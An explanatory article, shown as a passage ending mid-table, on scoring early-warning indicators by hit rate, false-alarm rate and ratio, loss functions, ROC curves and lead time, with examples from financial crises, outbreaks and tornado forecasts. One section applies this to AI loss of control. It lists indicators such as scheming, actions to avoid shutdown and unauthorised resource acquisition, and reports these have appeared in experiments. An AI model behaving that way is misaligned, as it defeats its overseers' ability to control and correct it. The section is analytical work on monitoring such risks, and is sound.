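# Scoring early-warning indicators by lead time and false-alarm rate

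## What it means for an indicator to warn

An early-warning indicator is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because they expect it to change before a harmful event. Central banks track credit growth for signs of a banking crisis, and health departments count symptoms reported in emergency rooms for signs of an outbreak. An indicator is useful only if it changes early enough for someone to act and rarely changes when no event is coming. Two professions have developed most of the methods for measuring these properties.

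Economists were the first to look for warnings in the data, prompted by a run of currency crises in the 1990s in Western Europe, then Mexico, then East Asia. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky (1997) proposed watching several economic series and treating an extreme reading in any of them as a warning that a currency crisis might follow within 24 months. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) published the method in a journal under the same title.

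Epidemiologists began working on this problem in the early 2000s, when the threat of bioterrorism led American health departments to build systems that scanned pharmacy sales, school absences and emergency-room complaints for signs of outbreaks that doctors had not yet diagnosed. Nobody had established that these systems were useful, and investigating their false alarms could be expensive. Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues therefore wrote guidance for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on how to evaluate them, *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks*. In *Approaches to the evaluation of outbreak detection methods*, Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 63 papers that tested outbreak detectors and found four main approaches, none of which had become standard.

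### Target events, signals and windows

*Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000) describes an early warning system as consisting of a precise definition of a crisis and a mechanism for predicting one. The definition has to come first because it gives the target event, the event the indicator is supposed to predict, a stated meaning and a date.

The same indicator reading can count as a hit under one definition of a crisis and a false alarm under another. Edison, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, defined currency crises using an index that combined the monthly percentage fall in a country's currency with the percentage loss of its foreign reserves, weighted so that the two parts varied equally. A crisis was any month in which the index was more than 2.5 standard deviations above that country's average. Earlier researchers had required three, so Edison's lower threshold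 produced more crises. Disease surveillance has the same difficulty. Watkins and colleagues describe a study of meningitis in Africa that defined an epidemic as at least 70 cases per 100,000 inhabitants in a year, and alternatively as at least 100. The measured performance of the detection methods changed with the threshold.

A signal, or alarm, is a reading of the indicator beyond a threshold the analyst fixed in advance. The threshold can be an upper or a lower limit. Edison counted both a steep fall in industrial output and a currency's rise far above its trend as signals.

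The warning window is the period before the event in which a signal counts as correct. Kaminsky used a window of 24 months, and Edison kept it. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *Evaluating EWIs* (2018), applied a three-year window to the British crises of 1991 and 2007. Every observation period outside all the windows is a quiet period. A signal's score can depend on the length of the window. For example, a signal 30 months before a crisis is a false alarm under Kaminsky's rule but correct under the BIS's.

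### The four outcomes

Once the analyst has fixed the event, the threshold and the window, every period falls into one of four categories. A signal inside a warning window is a hit, and no signal there is a miss. A signal outside a warning window is a false alarm, and no signal there is a correct silence.

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 monthly observations precede a crisis. An indicator signals in 30 of those 40 months and in 192 of the other 960.

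| | Crisis follows within the window | No crisis follows within the window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signal** | 30 hits | 192 false alarms | 222 |
| **No signal** | 10 misses | 768 correct silences | 778 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is 30 out of 40 pre-crisis months, or 75%. Other analysts, including those at the BIS, count the share of crises instead. The two figures can differ on the same data, so a hit rate means little unless its author says which share it is. For example, the 40 months could be the ten months before each of four crises. If the indicator signalled in every month before three of the crises and in none before the fourth, it warned of 75% of the crises. If the 30 hits were spread across all four periods, it warned of 100% of them.

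A high hit rate also doesn't prove much by itself. The Developmental Testbed Center (DTC) points out in *High-Resolution Hurricane Test* that forecasters can raise it artificially by forecasting the event more often. An indicator that signalled in all 1,000 months would have a perfect hit rate but provide no information about when the event would occur.

Overall accuracy counts both kinds of error, but it is a very poor measure when events are rare. The indicator in the table is right in 798 months out of 1,000, while one that never signalled would be right in 960. Meteorologists have known of this problem since John Finley's American tornado forecasts of 1884. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather-research body, lists 2,803 forecasts, with 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% were correct. A critic replied that anyone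 could reach 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

### False-alarm rate and false-alarm ratio

The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm ratio are different measures. The rate is the share of quiet periods in which the indicator signals, which in the example is 192 out of 960, or 20%. The ratio is the share of signals not followed by an event within the window, which is 192 out of 222, or 86%.

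The false-alarm rate divides the 192 false alarms by the number of quiet periods, and the false-alarm ratio divides them by the number of signals. An analyst comparing indicators will usually want the rate, because it measures how often an indicator signals when nothing is coming. An official who has just received a signal wants the ratio, because it gives the chance that this signal is false. Finley's forecasts had a false-alarm rate of only 2.6% (72 out of 2,752 occasions without a tornado) but a false-alarm ratio of 72%, so someone who heard only the rate would trust a tornado forecast far too much.

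Specialists also confuse the false-alarm ratio with the false-alarm rate. *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)*, a EUMeTrain lesson for weather forecasters, uses FAR for the ratio and notes that the rate is also called the "probability of false detection". *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, uses FAR for "false alarm rate" and gives a national value of 0.76 for tornado warnings in 2003. That figure is a ratio, because it means that about three in four warnings were not followed by a tornado. The paper's *Corrigendum* (2009), titled "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", also notes that the original four-outcome table was laid out the wrong way round.

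What drives the two measures apart is the base rate, meaning how common pre-event periods are among all periods. In the example it is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. There are 24 quiet months for every month that precedes a crisis, so a signal in one quiet month out of five is enough to bury the hits. With *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate, the relation is

false-alarm ratio = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*].

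In the example, the false-alarm ratio is 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.030), or 86%. The same indicator, with its 75% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate, would have a ratio of 21% in a setting where half of all periods precede a crisis, and 99.6% where only one period in 1,000 does. To get the ratio down to 50% at the original base rate without losing any hits, the analyst would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to about 3%.

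Reinhart, Goldstein and Kaminsky (2000), in *Early Warning System*, scored the same indicators against 87 currency crises and 29 banking crises. For stock prices, the noise-to-signal ratio (the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate) was 0.46 for both kinds of crisis, so by that measure stock prices predicted both equally well. Yet a currency crisis followed 47.6% of the signals and a banking crisis only 23.4%. The difference comes from the base rates, which by their figures were about 29% for currency crises and 12% for banking crises.

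An indicator with a false-alarm ratio of 86% can still be useful. In the worked example, a crisis follows 13.5% of the periods with a signal and 1.3% of those without one, so the risk is about ten times as high after a signal. Whether that justifies action depends on what the action costs. It may well justify a closer look at a country's banks but is unlikely to justify closing them.

For very rare events, even good detectors produce almost nothing but false alarms. Buehler and colleagues acknowledged this for bioterrorism, writing that as long as an attack remains extremely unlikely, the share of signals that turn out to be attacks will stay near zero and health departments will have to tolerate a steady number of other signals. They saw part of the systems' value in other uses, such as detecting natural outbreaks.

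### Lead time and response time

The four-outcome table counts any signal inside the window as a hit, whether it came a year before the crisis or the day before.

Lead time is the time from the signal to the event. Response time is the time people need to take the action the warning is meant to prompt. If the lead time is shorter than the response time, the action comes too late to prevent the harm, and even a correct signal leaves the people who relied on it no better off than a miss would. They may be worse off if they paid for a response that could no longer help.

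The four crises from the worked example show how much timing can matter. Suppose the indicator starts signalling ten months before two of the crises, eight months before the third and two months before the fourth, and continues until each crisis breaks out. It then scores 30 hits, as in the table, and warns of all four crises. If a regulator needs six months to make banks hold more capital, the warning comes in time for three crises. If the regulator needs nine months, it comes in time for only two, although the hit rate is the same.

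Response time is easy to underestimate because an alarm sets off a series of steps. Buehler and colleagues measure the timeliness of outbreak surveillance from exposure to the start of a public health intervention, with milestones in between. People fall ill, and some of them buy medicine or see a doctor. A shop or clinic records the visit, processes the record and sends it to the health department, where an algorithm may raise an alert. Staff then have to decide whether to investigate, confirm that the outbreak is real and choose a measure against it. A faster algorithm shortens one of these steps, but the gain may disappear if records arrive once a week or nobody is on duty to read the alert.

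Outbreak detection also differs from crisis prediction because the harm has usually begun before the signal. The first people exposed are already infected, and the warning is valuable for the cases it can still prevent. Analysts therefore need a reference point for timeliness other than the start of the harm, and many use the epidemic's peak.

Early signals are harder to score, because if officials act on a warning and avert the crisis, the warning counts as a false alarm.

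### AI loss of control

AI loss of control is a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. If an AI system breaks its restrictions and its operators then stop it, that is a lesser event, though it may resemble the beginning of a loss of control.

Other definitions of loss of control set different thresholds. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared those in use and found no consensus. The *International AI Safety Report* and the original Singapore Consensus, two documents by large groups of experts, define it as having no clear path back to control, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain; "bounded"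 loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain; "strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, such as human extinction. They warn that without an agreed definition, people may raise false alarms over lesser events. Scoring also then lacks a fixed target event, so nobody can say which alarms were false.

Governments and institutes are adopting indicators. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers of the most advanced AI should identify and report, and the European code obliges developers to assess the risk. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from July 2026, gives loss-of-control risk assessment its own heading. The most explicit scheme is in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*,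 which borrows its method from intelligence agencies. It lists seven indicators, including scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the system's developers did not intend while appearing to obey), actions to avoid shutdown, and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Its warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control).

The Institute for Security and Technology says all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed products, but concedes that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

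If the target event is loss of control in the full sense, the first column of the four-outcome table is empty for such an indicator, because the event has not happened and there are no pre-event periods to count. The hit rate and lead time therefore can't be calculated. Every signal whose warning window has closed counts as a false alarm, so the false-alarm ratio is 100% whether the indicator is good or useless.

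When an event has never happened, its indicators have to be scored on surrogates, which are lesser or simulated events. Buehler and colleagues recommended this for bioterrorism, arguing that a system meant to catch an attack should first show that it does not miss the yearly rise in influenza or an outbreak of food poisoning. For AI, the nearest equivalents are lesser events in which a system escapes its restrictions and people regain control.

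## Scores for a threshold: noise-to-signal ratios, loss functions and ROC curves

An indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold. A threshold that is easier to cross produces more hits but usually more false alarms, so anyone choosing between thresholds or indicators has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. Economists have proposed several scores for making this choice. Most can be calculated from only the four numbers in the table, but different scores can rank the same thresholds differently.

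### The noise-to-signal ratio

For the indicator in the worked example, the noise-to-signal ratio (false-alarm rate over hit rate) is 0.20 / 0.75, or 0.27. An indicator that signals at random scores 1, because it signals equally often in both kinds of month.

The ratio also shows how far a signal should change someone's estimate of the risk. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate (counted by months) and *f* for the false-alarm rate, hits make up a share *bh* of all months and false alarms a share (1 − *b*)*f*. Dividing the first by the second gives

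odds after a signal = *bh* / [(1 − *b*)*f*] = prior odds / noise-to-signal ratio.

In the example, the prior odds of a crisis are 40 to 960, or 0.042. Dividing by the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.27 gives odds of 0.156, or 30 hits to 192 false alarms, so a signal raises the chance of a crisis from 4% to about 13.5%. The same rule explains why, in the data of Reinhart and colleagues, currency crises followed stock-price signals about twice as often as banking crises did, although the noise-to-signal ratio was the same for both.

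*Early Warning Systems* (Candelon, Dumitrescu and Hurlin, 2009) defines the noise-to-signal ratio differently, as the number of false alarms divided by the number of hits. The worked example scores 192 / 30, or 6.4, on that definition, and a reader who expected a ratio of rates would think the indicator was far worse than chance.

Readers can also easily mistake the ratio of rates for a ratio of counts. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, BIS, 2018) describes a ratio of roughly 20% as one false crisis call for every five correct ones. That would hold only if pre-crisis and quiet periods were equally common. Elsewhere, the article gives a rule of thumb that a crisis follows only about half of threshold breaches.

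### Why the lowest ratio can be a poor choice

Candelon and colleagues recount that Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set each indicator's threshold where its noise-to-signal ratio was lowest, and gave indicators with lower ratios more weight in their combined warning. But the ratio is often lowest at an extreme threshold that the indicator rarely crosses.

Suppose the analyst in the worked example tries a much stricter threshold, so the indicator signals in only 4 of the 40 pre-crisis months and 8 of the 960 quiet months. The hit rate falls to 10% and the false-alarm rate to 0.8%, so the noise-to-signal ratio drops from 0.27 to 0.08. By this score the stricter threshold is more than three times as good, although it misses 36 of the 40 pre-crisis months. A threshold that produced one hit and no false alarms would score zero, the best possible ratio.

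Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, note that earlier work had shown that when crises are rare, minimising the noise-to-signal ratio can lead to thresholds that miss a large share of them.

The usual fix is to require a minimum hit rate and minimise the ratio only among thresholds that meet it. Aldasoro and colleagues required an indicator to signal at least two thirds of crises. In the worked example, applying the same rule to months would exclude the strict threshold and keep the original one.

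The two-thirds minimum is hard to defend as more than a convention. Aldasoro and colleagues say they would ideally have used policymakers' own view of the trade-off between the two errors, but that nobody can establish it with any precision because there is too little experience to estimate the costs and benefits. Raising the minimum to 90% of crises lowered the threshold for the credit-to-GDP gap, a measure of unusually high lending, from 9 percentage points to 4.

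### What a miss costs

A more direct approach is to assign a loss to each error. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of one unit, for a month of precautions when no crisis is coming, and a missed month has a loss of some multiple of that. Hits and correct silences have no loss. A regulator can then add up the losses from four policies over the 1,000 months.

| Policy | Miss costs 1 | Miss costs 3 | Miss costs 24 | Miss costs 100 |
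|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Never act** | 40 | 120 | 960 | 4,000 |
| **Act on the strict threshold** | 44 | 116 | 872 | 3,608 |
| **Act on the original threshold** | 202 | 222 | 432 | 1,192 |
| **Always act** | 960 | 960 | 960 | 960 |

Each policy has the lowest loss in one of the columns. Compared with never acting, the original threshold prevents 30 misses and adds 192 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss is more than 192 / 30, or 6.4, times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with always acting, it avoids 768 false alarms but adds 10 misses, so it is worth using only if a miss is less than 768 / 10, or 76.8, times as bad. Above 76.8, the regulator should take precautions every month, whatever the indicator's reading.

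These limits follow from the chance of a crisis in months with and without a signal. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile whenever the chance of a crisis is above 1 / (1 + *c*). When *c* is 6.4, this break-even chance is 13.5%, the risk after a signal. When *c* is 76.8, it is 1.3%, the risk after no signal. Between those two values of *c*, precautions are worthwhile only after a signal.

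In this calculation, the strict threshold has the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, but it gives the smallest loss only when a miss is between 2 and about 7 times as bad as a false alarm. Anyone who chooses it for its ratio accepts that weighting, probably without knowing it.

The cost ratio depends on the response as well as the crisis. Asking banks for extra data costs very little, so the ratio may be well above 76.8, in which case the regulator should do it all the time. Closing banks is so expensive that the ratio may be below 2, in which case no signal at either threshold can justify it. The indicator is useful for decisions between these two, such as temporarily making banks hold more capital.

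The figures depend on what the analyst counts as a miss. If the 10 missed months all precede the same crisis, as in one version of the worked example, the indicator warns of three crises out of four. Acting on its signals is then better than never acting if a crisis costs more than 64 times as much as a month of needless precautions (192 false alarms divided by three crises averted). If the hits are spread across all four crises and one signal is enough to avert each, the figure falls to 48. Acting on the signals is then also better than always acting, however much a crisis costs, because always acting would add 768 false alarms and avert no more crises.

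### Loss functions and usefulness

Economists write this kind of calculation as a loss function, which weights each of the two errors by how much the policymaker dislikes it and then adds them. They usually call a miss a type I error and a false alarm a type II error.

In one of the earliest versions, *Monitoring Banking Sector Fragility*, Detragiache and Demirgüç-Kunt (1999) used a statistical model to combine several economic series into a single probability of a banking crisis. They showed how a monitoring system could be adjusted to how the decision maker weighs missed crises against false alarms, and suggested using the system as a preliminary screen to reduce the cost of precautions.

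Alessi and Detken (2009), in *`Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, applied the idea to central banks deciding whether to act against a boom in asset prices. Their loss function is

loss = *θ* × miss rate + (1 − *θ*) × false-alarm rate,

where the miss rate is the share of pre-event periods without a signal and *θ* (theta), between 0 and 1, is the weight on misses. A central banker who ignores the indicator misses everything and has a loss of *θ*. One who always acts has a loss of 1 − *θ*. Alessi and Detken define an indicator's usefulness as the smaller of these two losses minus the loss from following the indicator.

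With *θ* at 0.5, the original threshold in the worked example has a loss of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.225. Either simple policy would have a loss of 0.5, so the usefulness is 0.275. With *θ* at 0.2, the loss is 0.21, while ignoring the indicator would give 0.20, so the usefulness is −0.01. The noise-to-signal ratio is 0.27 in both cases. This is why Alessi and Detken argue that a ratio below 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an indicator to be useful.

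Setting *θ* at 0.5 gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight, but when events are rare, this penalises a missed month much more than a false alarm. Here, each missed month adds 1/40 to the miss rate and each false alarm adds only 1/960 to the false-alarm rate, so a missed month counts 24 times as much. The original threshold is useful for any *θ* between 0.21 and 0.76, which corresponds to cost ratios from 6.4 to 76.8.

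Kuiper's score, a popular measure that Candelon and colleagues include among theirs, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 0.55 in the example. It has no preference parameter, but it implies the same valuation, because the threshold that maximises it is always the one with the smallest loss when *θ* is 0.5.

Alessi and Detken thought a *θ* below 0.5 realistic for central bankers, but said the financial crisis might have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the bust with low interest rates and emergency lending, whereas one that ends a boom on a false alarm faces public anger. Even a correct intervention may attract criticism because nobody can observe the bust it prevented. A central banker with a *θ* below 0.5 can still give a missed month more weight than a false alarm. At the base rate in the worked example, a *θ* of 0.4 gives a missed month 16 times the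 weight.

Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers’ loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, therefore brought the base rate into the formula. His loss function weights individual errors:

loss = *μ* × (misses / all periods) + (1 − *μ*) × (false alarms / all periods).

Here *μ* (mu) is the weight on a single miss, so 0.5 does mean that a miss and a false alarm count equally. In the worked example, that gives a loss of 0.5 × 0.010 + 0.5 × 0.192, or 0.101. Someone with those preferences would do better to ignore the indicator, which would give a loss of only 0.020. With *μ* at 0.96, a miss counts 24 times as much as a false alarm, and the loss is 0.017, against 0.038 for the better of always signalling and never signalling. Sarlin also expresses the reduction in loss as a share of what a perfect indicator would achieve, which here is 55%.

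In a comment with the same title, Alessi and Detken (2014) objected that Sarlin's approach is not robust to small changes in the preference parameter and is difficult to use for policy. The worked example illustrates the problem, since the original threshold is useful only when *μ* is between 0.865 and 0.987. Few officials could say whether their preference is 0.96 or 0.99, but moving from 0.96 to 0.98 raises the cost ratio from 24 to 49, and at 0.99 the regulator should ignore the readings and always act.

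The disagreement is mostly about how to express a preference. Sarlin and von Schweinitz show that every *μ* has a matching *θ* for which the two formulas differ only by a constant factor and therefore select the same threshold. They add that the matching *θ* changes with the base rate, so an analyst who keeps *θ* fixed while crises become rarer changes the assumed cost of each error. Stating the cost ratio directly, such as 24 to 1, avoids both *θ*'s dependence on the base rate and the compressed scale of *μ*.

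Sarlin and von Schweinitz also object to choosing the threshold that would have minimised the loss on past data, whatever the loss formula. Such a threshold partly fits chance events in that data, and it shifts as new observations arrive, so a warning may appear or vanish although the country's situation has not changed. They propose fixing the threshold in advance from the costs alone. If a model produces a probability of crisis and a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the policymaker should act whenever the probability exceeds 20%. On simulated data and two existing crisis models that they rebuilt, thresholds set this way performed better on average on data not used to fit the models. The method needs probabilities that are right on average, so an analyst with a raw indicator must first convert its readings into probabilities.

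Loss functions also differ in the loss they assign to a hit. The table of policies assigns none, although precautions cost just as much when a crisis is coming. Alessi and Detken describe a version by Bussière and Fratzscher that assigns a loss to every signal, right or wrong. In the worked example, this changes the limits only from 6.4 and 76.8 to 7.4 and 77.8, because few of the signals are hits. It would matter more for an indicator whose signals were usually right.

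### The ROC curve

When analysts can't agree on how to weigh missed events against false alarms, they often compare indicators across all thresholds at once. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the indicator never signals, and ends in the top right, where it always does. An uninformative indicator follows the diagonal between them. A perfect one reaches the top left corner, where it signals every event and raises no false alarms.

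The BIS illustrates this with the credit-to-GDP gap in the United Kingdom. The gap is the ratio of credit to GDP minus its long-run trend, in percentage points. The data start in 1980 and include two crises, in 1991 and 2007. The gap rose above 9 in the three years before each crisis, so at a threshold of 9 the hit rate, counted by crises, is 100%. Raising the threshold removes some of the false alarms, but above 11.5 the indicator no longer signals before 2007 and the hit rate falls to 50%. Lowering the threshold below 9 only adds false alarms, since the indicator already signals before both crises.

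With two crises, the hit rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so the British curve has just two steps. The best threshold based on the British record alone would be about 11.5, the highest that catches both crises. That number depends entirely on how far the gap rose before 2007, and another crisis could easily have followed a lower peak. The BIS instead took its threshold of 9 from a sample of many countries.

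On this graph, a straight line from the bottom left corner to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. The point with the steepest line therefore has the lowest ratio. Many ROC curves rise steeply at first and then flatten, so this point is near the corner, where the indicator almost never signals. The BIS avoids this problem by choosing the lowest ratio only among points with a hit rate of at least 66%.

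The area under the curve (AUC) summarises the graph in one number, which is 0.5 for an uninformative indicator and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the points for the two thresholds in the worked example to the corners with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.78. Candelon and colleagues interpret the AUC as the probability that the indicator has a more alarming reading in a randomly chosen pre-crisis month than in a randomly chosen quiet month. It therefore measures how well the indicator ranks months by risk, but does not show where to set the threshold.

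### What the AUC leaves out

Much of the area under a typical ROC curve comes from thresholds that nobody would use. In the worked example, about 90% of the area lies to the right of the original threshold, where the indicator would signal in more than a fifth of quiet months.

This can change which indicator looks better. Suppose a rival indicator has a hit rate of 60% at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and 100% at a false-alarm rate of 40%. Its AUC is 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the original. But a regulator who can't accept false alarms in more than 20% of quiet months would catch 60% of pre-crisis months with the rival and 75% with the original.

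The partial AUC addresses this problem. Alessi, Detken and Oprică, in *On the Evaluation of Early Warning Models for Financial Crises*, define it as the area under the part of the curve that matches a realistic range of policymakers' preferences. If the regulator's limit is a false-alarm rate of 20%, the original indicator covers 41% of the available area up to that limit and the rival only 30%, so the ranking reverses. An uninformative indicator would cover 10%. However, the analyst has to choose the range, which requires judging how serious each of the two errors is.

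The AUC also does not depend on the base rate, because each axis of the ROC curve shows a share within one kind of period. An indicator's AUC of 0.78 stays the same whether events follow one month in 25 or one in 1,000, although a much larger share of its signals is false in the second case. The AUC is therefore convenient for comparing how well indicators separate the two kinds of period in different samples, but a poor guide to how much to trust a signal.

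Precision-recall curves restore that information by plotting precision against recall across all thresholds. Recall is another name for the hit rate, and precision is the share of signals followed by an event, or one minus the false-alarm ratio.

| Policy | Recall | Precision, base rate 4% | Precision, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict threshold** | 10% | 33% | 1.2% |
| **Original threshold** | 75% | 13.5% | 0.4% |
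| **Always signal** | 100% | 4% | 0.1% |

The ROC curve would be identical for both base rates, while the precision-recall curve shows that nearly all the signals are false when events are rare. But the chance level of a precision-recall curve is the base rate rather than a fixed 0.5, so analysts cannot directly compare curves from samples with different base rates. For example, a precision of 13.5% is well above chance where 4% of months precede a crisis, but below chance where 20% do.

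Neither curve measures timing, because a signal at the end of the warning window counts as much as one at the start. Aldasoro and colleagues partly address this by calculating a separate AUC for each of the 12 quarters before a crisis.

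## Scores for timing: lead-time distributions and detection delay

The simplest way to report an indicator's timing is to average its lead times. But two indicators can each signal before eight of the same ten crises, with the same average lead time, and still differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who needs a fixed amount of time to respond.

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
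| **Lead times in months** | 20, 18, 14, 9, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 11, 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8 |
| **Average lead time** | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| **Hit rate, by crises** | 80% | 80% |
| **Useful hit rate, 6-month response** | 50% | 80% |
| **Useful hit rate, 12-month response** | 30% | 0% |

The useful hit rate is the share of all events that an indicator signals with a lead time at least as long as the response time. Five of indicator A's lead times are six months or longer, so a regulator who needs six months to respond gets a usable warning of five crises out of ten. Indicator B gives that regulator a usable warning of eight. If the response takes a year, indicator A gives a usable warning of three crises and indicator B of none.

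An analyst who doesn't know the response time can plot the useful hit rate against every possible response time. The curve starts at the ordinary hit rate, because any signal is early enough for a response that takes no time, and steps down at each lead time in the data. It shows the whole distribution of lead times, and readers can find the useful hit rate for their own response time. It leaves out false alarms, so it needs to be shown with the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

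### Choices that change the lead time

A missed event has no lead time, so an average over hits leaves it out. An indicator can therefore score better by missing events it would otherwise have signalled late. Suppose an analyst raises indicator A's threshold, so that the three shortest warnings disappear and the other five come a month later, at 19, 17, 13, 8 and 6 months before the crisis. Every crisis that had a warning now has a later one or none, yet the average lead time rises from 9.4 to 12.6 months. If misses count as a lead of zero, the average falls from 7.5 to 6.3 months. The useful hit rate can't rise after such a change, because its denominator includes every event. For a response that takes three months, it drops from 60% to 50%.

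The analyst also has to decide which signal to measure lead time from. Suppose an indicator rises above its threshold 20 months before a crisis, falls back after one month, then rises above it again six months before the crisis and stays there. The lead time is 20 months from the first signal and six months from the first lasting one. The 20-month figure is right only if officials would have acted on a single month's reading.

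"Lasting" also needs a definition. If it means that the signal continued until the event, nobody could have known beforehand that the signal was lasting. If it means three months in a row above the threshold, officials can apply the rule as the data arrive, but lead time should be measured from the third month, when they would first have known.

The lead time can't exceed the length of the warning window. A longer window also makes it more likely that an alarm will fall inside it by chance. An alarm that goes off at random on one day in ten will sound at least once in 96% of 30-day windows, and in those windows it first sounds an average of 22 days before the end. A lead time of three weeks may therefore be no better than chance.

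### One index with three lead times

Farzulla and Maksakov (2026), in *ASRI*, show how much these choices can change a result. Their Aggregated Systemic Risk Index combines measures of stress in cryptocurrency markets into a daily score from 0 to 100. They tested it on four crises: the collapse of the Terra and Luna currencies in May 2022, the failures of the crypto firms Celsius and Three Arrows Capital a month later, the bankruptcy of the exchange FTX that November, and the American banking crisis around Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The last column of the table applies a 14-day response time to their lead times.

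| Method | Lead times in days | Average over hits | Useful hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Index reaches 50** | 19, 22, 15 and one miss | 19 | 75% |
| **Index reaches 50, one input recalculated** | 12, 3, 1 and one miss | 5 | 0% |
| **Index reaches a threshold set on data from before each crisis** | 30, 30, 28, 15 | 26 | 100% |

The first two methods define lead time the same way. Their results differ because of one input to the index, which measures how far the money held in decentralised finance (blockchain-based financial services) has fallen from its peak. In the original index, the peak is the highest value so far. After mid-2022 the total never regained its level of late 2021, so this input stayed at its maximum for about 85% of 2022 to 2024. That added roughly 12 points to the index, which made it cross the fixed threshold of 50 earlier. When Farzulla and Maksakov replaced the input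 with the percentage change over 30 days, the index still signalled before the same three crises, but the average lead fell to five days, which they call the more honest figure.

Both averages leave out Terra/Luna, the costliest of the crypto failures, because the index missed it, peaking at 46 in the 30 days before. Counting that miss as a lead time of zero reduces the averages to 14 days and 4 days.

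The third method catches all four crises. For each one, Farzulla and Maksakov set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the index's earlier readings, so it used no information from the crisis or anything later. But for the first two crises, these thresholds were so low that the index was above them on 47% to 59% of all days in its history, and a crisis followed only 11% to 13% of those alarm days. A random alarm that sounded on half of all days would first sound, on average, 29 days before the end of a 30-day window, compared with 26 days for the index. The comparison isn't exact, because the index stays high or low for long stretches, but it shows that a 26-day lead is weak evidence of predictive skill on its own. Farzulla and Maksakov treat this result as evidence that the index doesn't depend on hindsight, not as a clean record of prediction.

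They also measured when the index first rose 1.5 standard deviations above its recent average, looking back at most 30 days from each crisis. The lead times were 29 or 30 days for all four crises, mainly because of that limit. Without it, they ranged from 38 to 90 days.

Having only four crises is a limitation under any definition. The index also separates pre-crisis days from other days no better than the VIX, a standard measure of expected volatility in American share prices. The AUC is 0.866 for the index and 0.875 for the VIX, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

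### A separate AUC for each horizon

Lead times depend on a threshold, but the quarter-by-quarter AUCs that Aldasoro and colleagues calculated do not. Their approach extends a method from Drehmann and Juselius (2014). That paper, *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, turned what bank regulators need into conditions that an indicator can pass or fail.

The method calculates a separate AUC for each horizon. For a horizon of eight quarters, the analyst compares the indicator's readings exactly eight quarters before each crisis with its readings from quiet periods, ignoring all other pre-crisis quarters. Repeating the calculation for each of the 20 quarters before a crisis shows how the indicator's quality changes as the crisis approaches. Drehmann and Juselius drop the two years after a crisis begins, since predicting another crisis makes no sense then.

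The first of the two requirements an indicator has to meet on this profile concerns timing. Yildirim and Sanyal, who apply the same criteria to six other countries in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Early Warning Indicators* (2022), say the signal should come at least a year and a half but no more than five years before the crisis. The lower limit reflects the time officials and banks need to respond. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (2012), a draft of the study, Drehmann and Juselius point out that international rules give banks a year to comply with a higher capital requirement, that statistics arrive late, and that officials watch a trend for some time before acting on it. The upper limit is more of a judgement. Booms are popular, and a measure that officials introduce many years before a crisis may lose political support before the crisis comes.

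The second requirement is stability. The signal should not weaken as the crisis approaches, because officials achieve little if they tighten the rules after one reading and relax them after the next. For Yildirim and Sanyal, the test is whether the AUC increases towards the crisis. *Credit-to-GDP gaps*, a presentation for the BIS (Dembiermont, 2016), describes a stable signal as one that does not reverse direction before the crisis.

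The draft compares four indicators across 27 countries and 25 crises. One indicator, the debt service ratio, is the share of income that households and firms spend on interest and loan repayments. In the first column of figures, a signal counts as correct if a crisis followed at any time within five years.

| Indicator | AUC, five-year window | AUC at separate horizons |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit-to-GDP gap** | 0.93 | About 0.80 throughout, from 0.75 in the fifth year before the crisis to 0.84 in the second |
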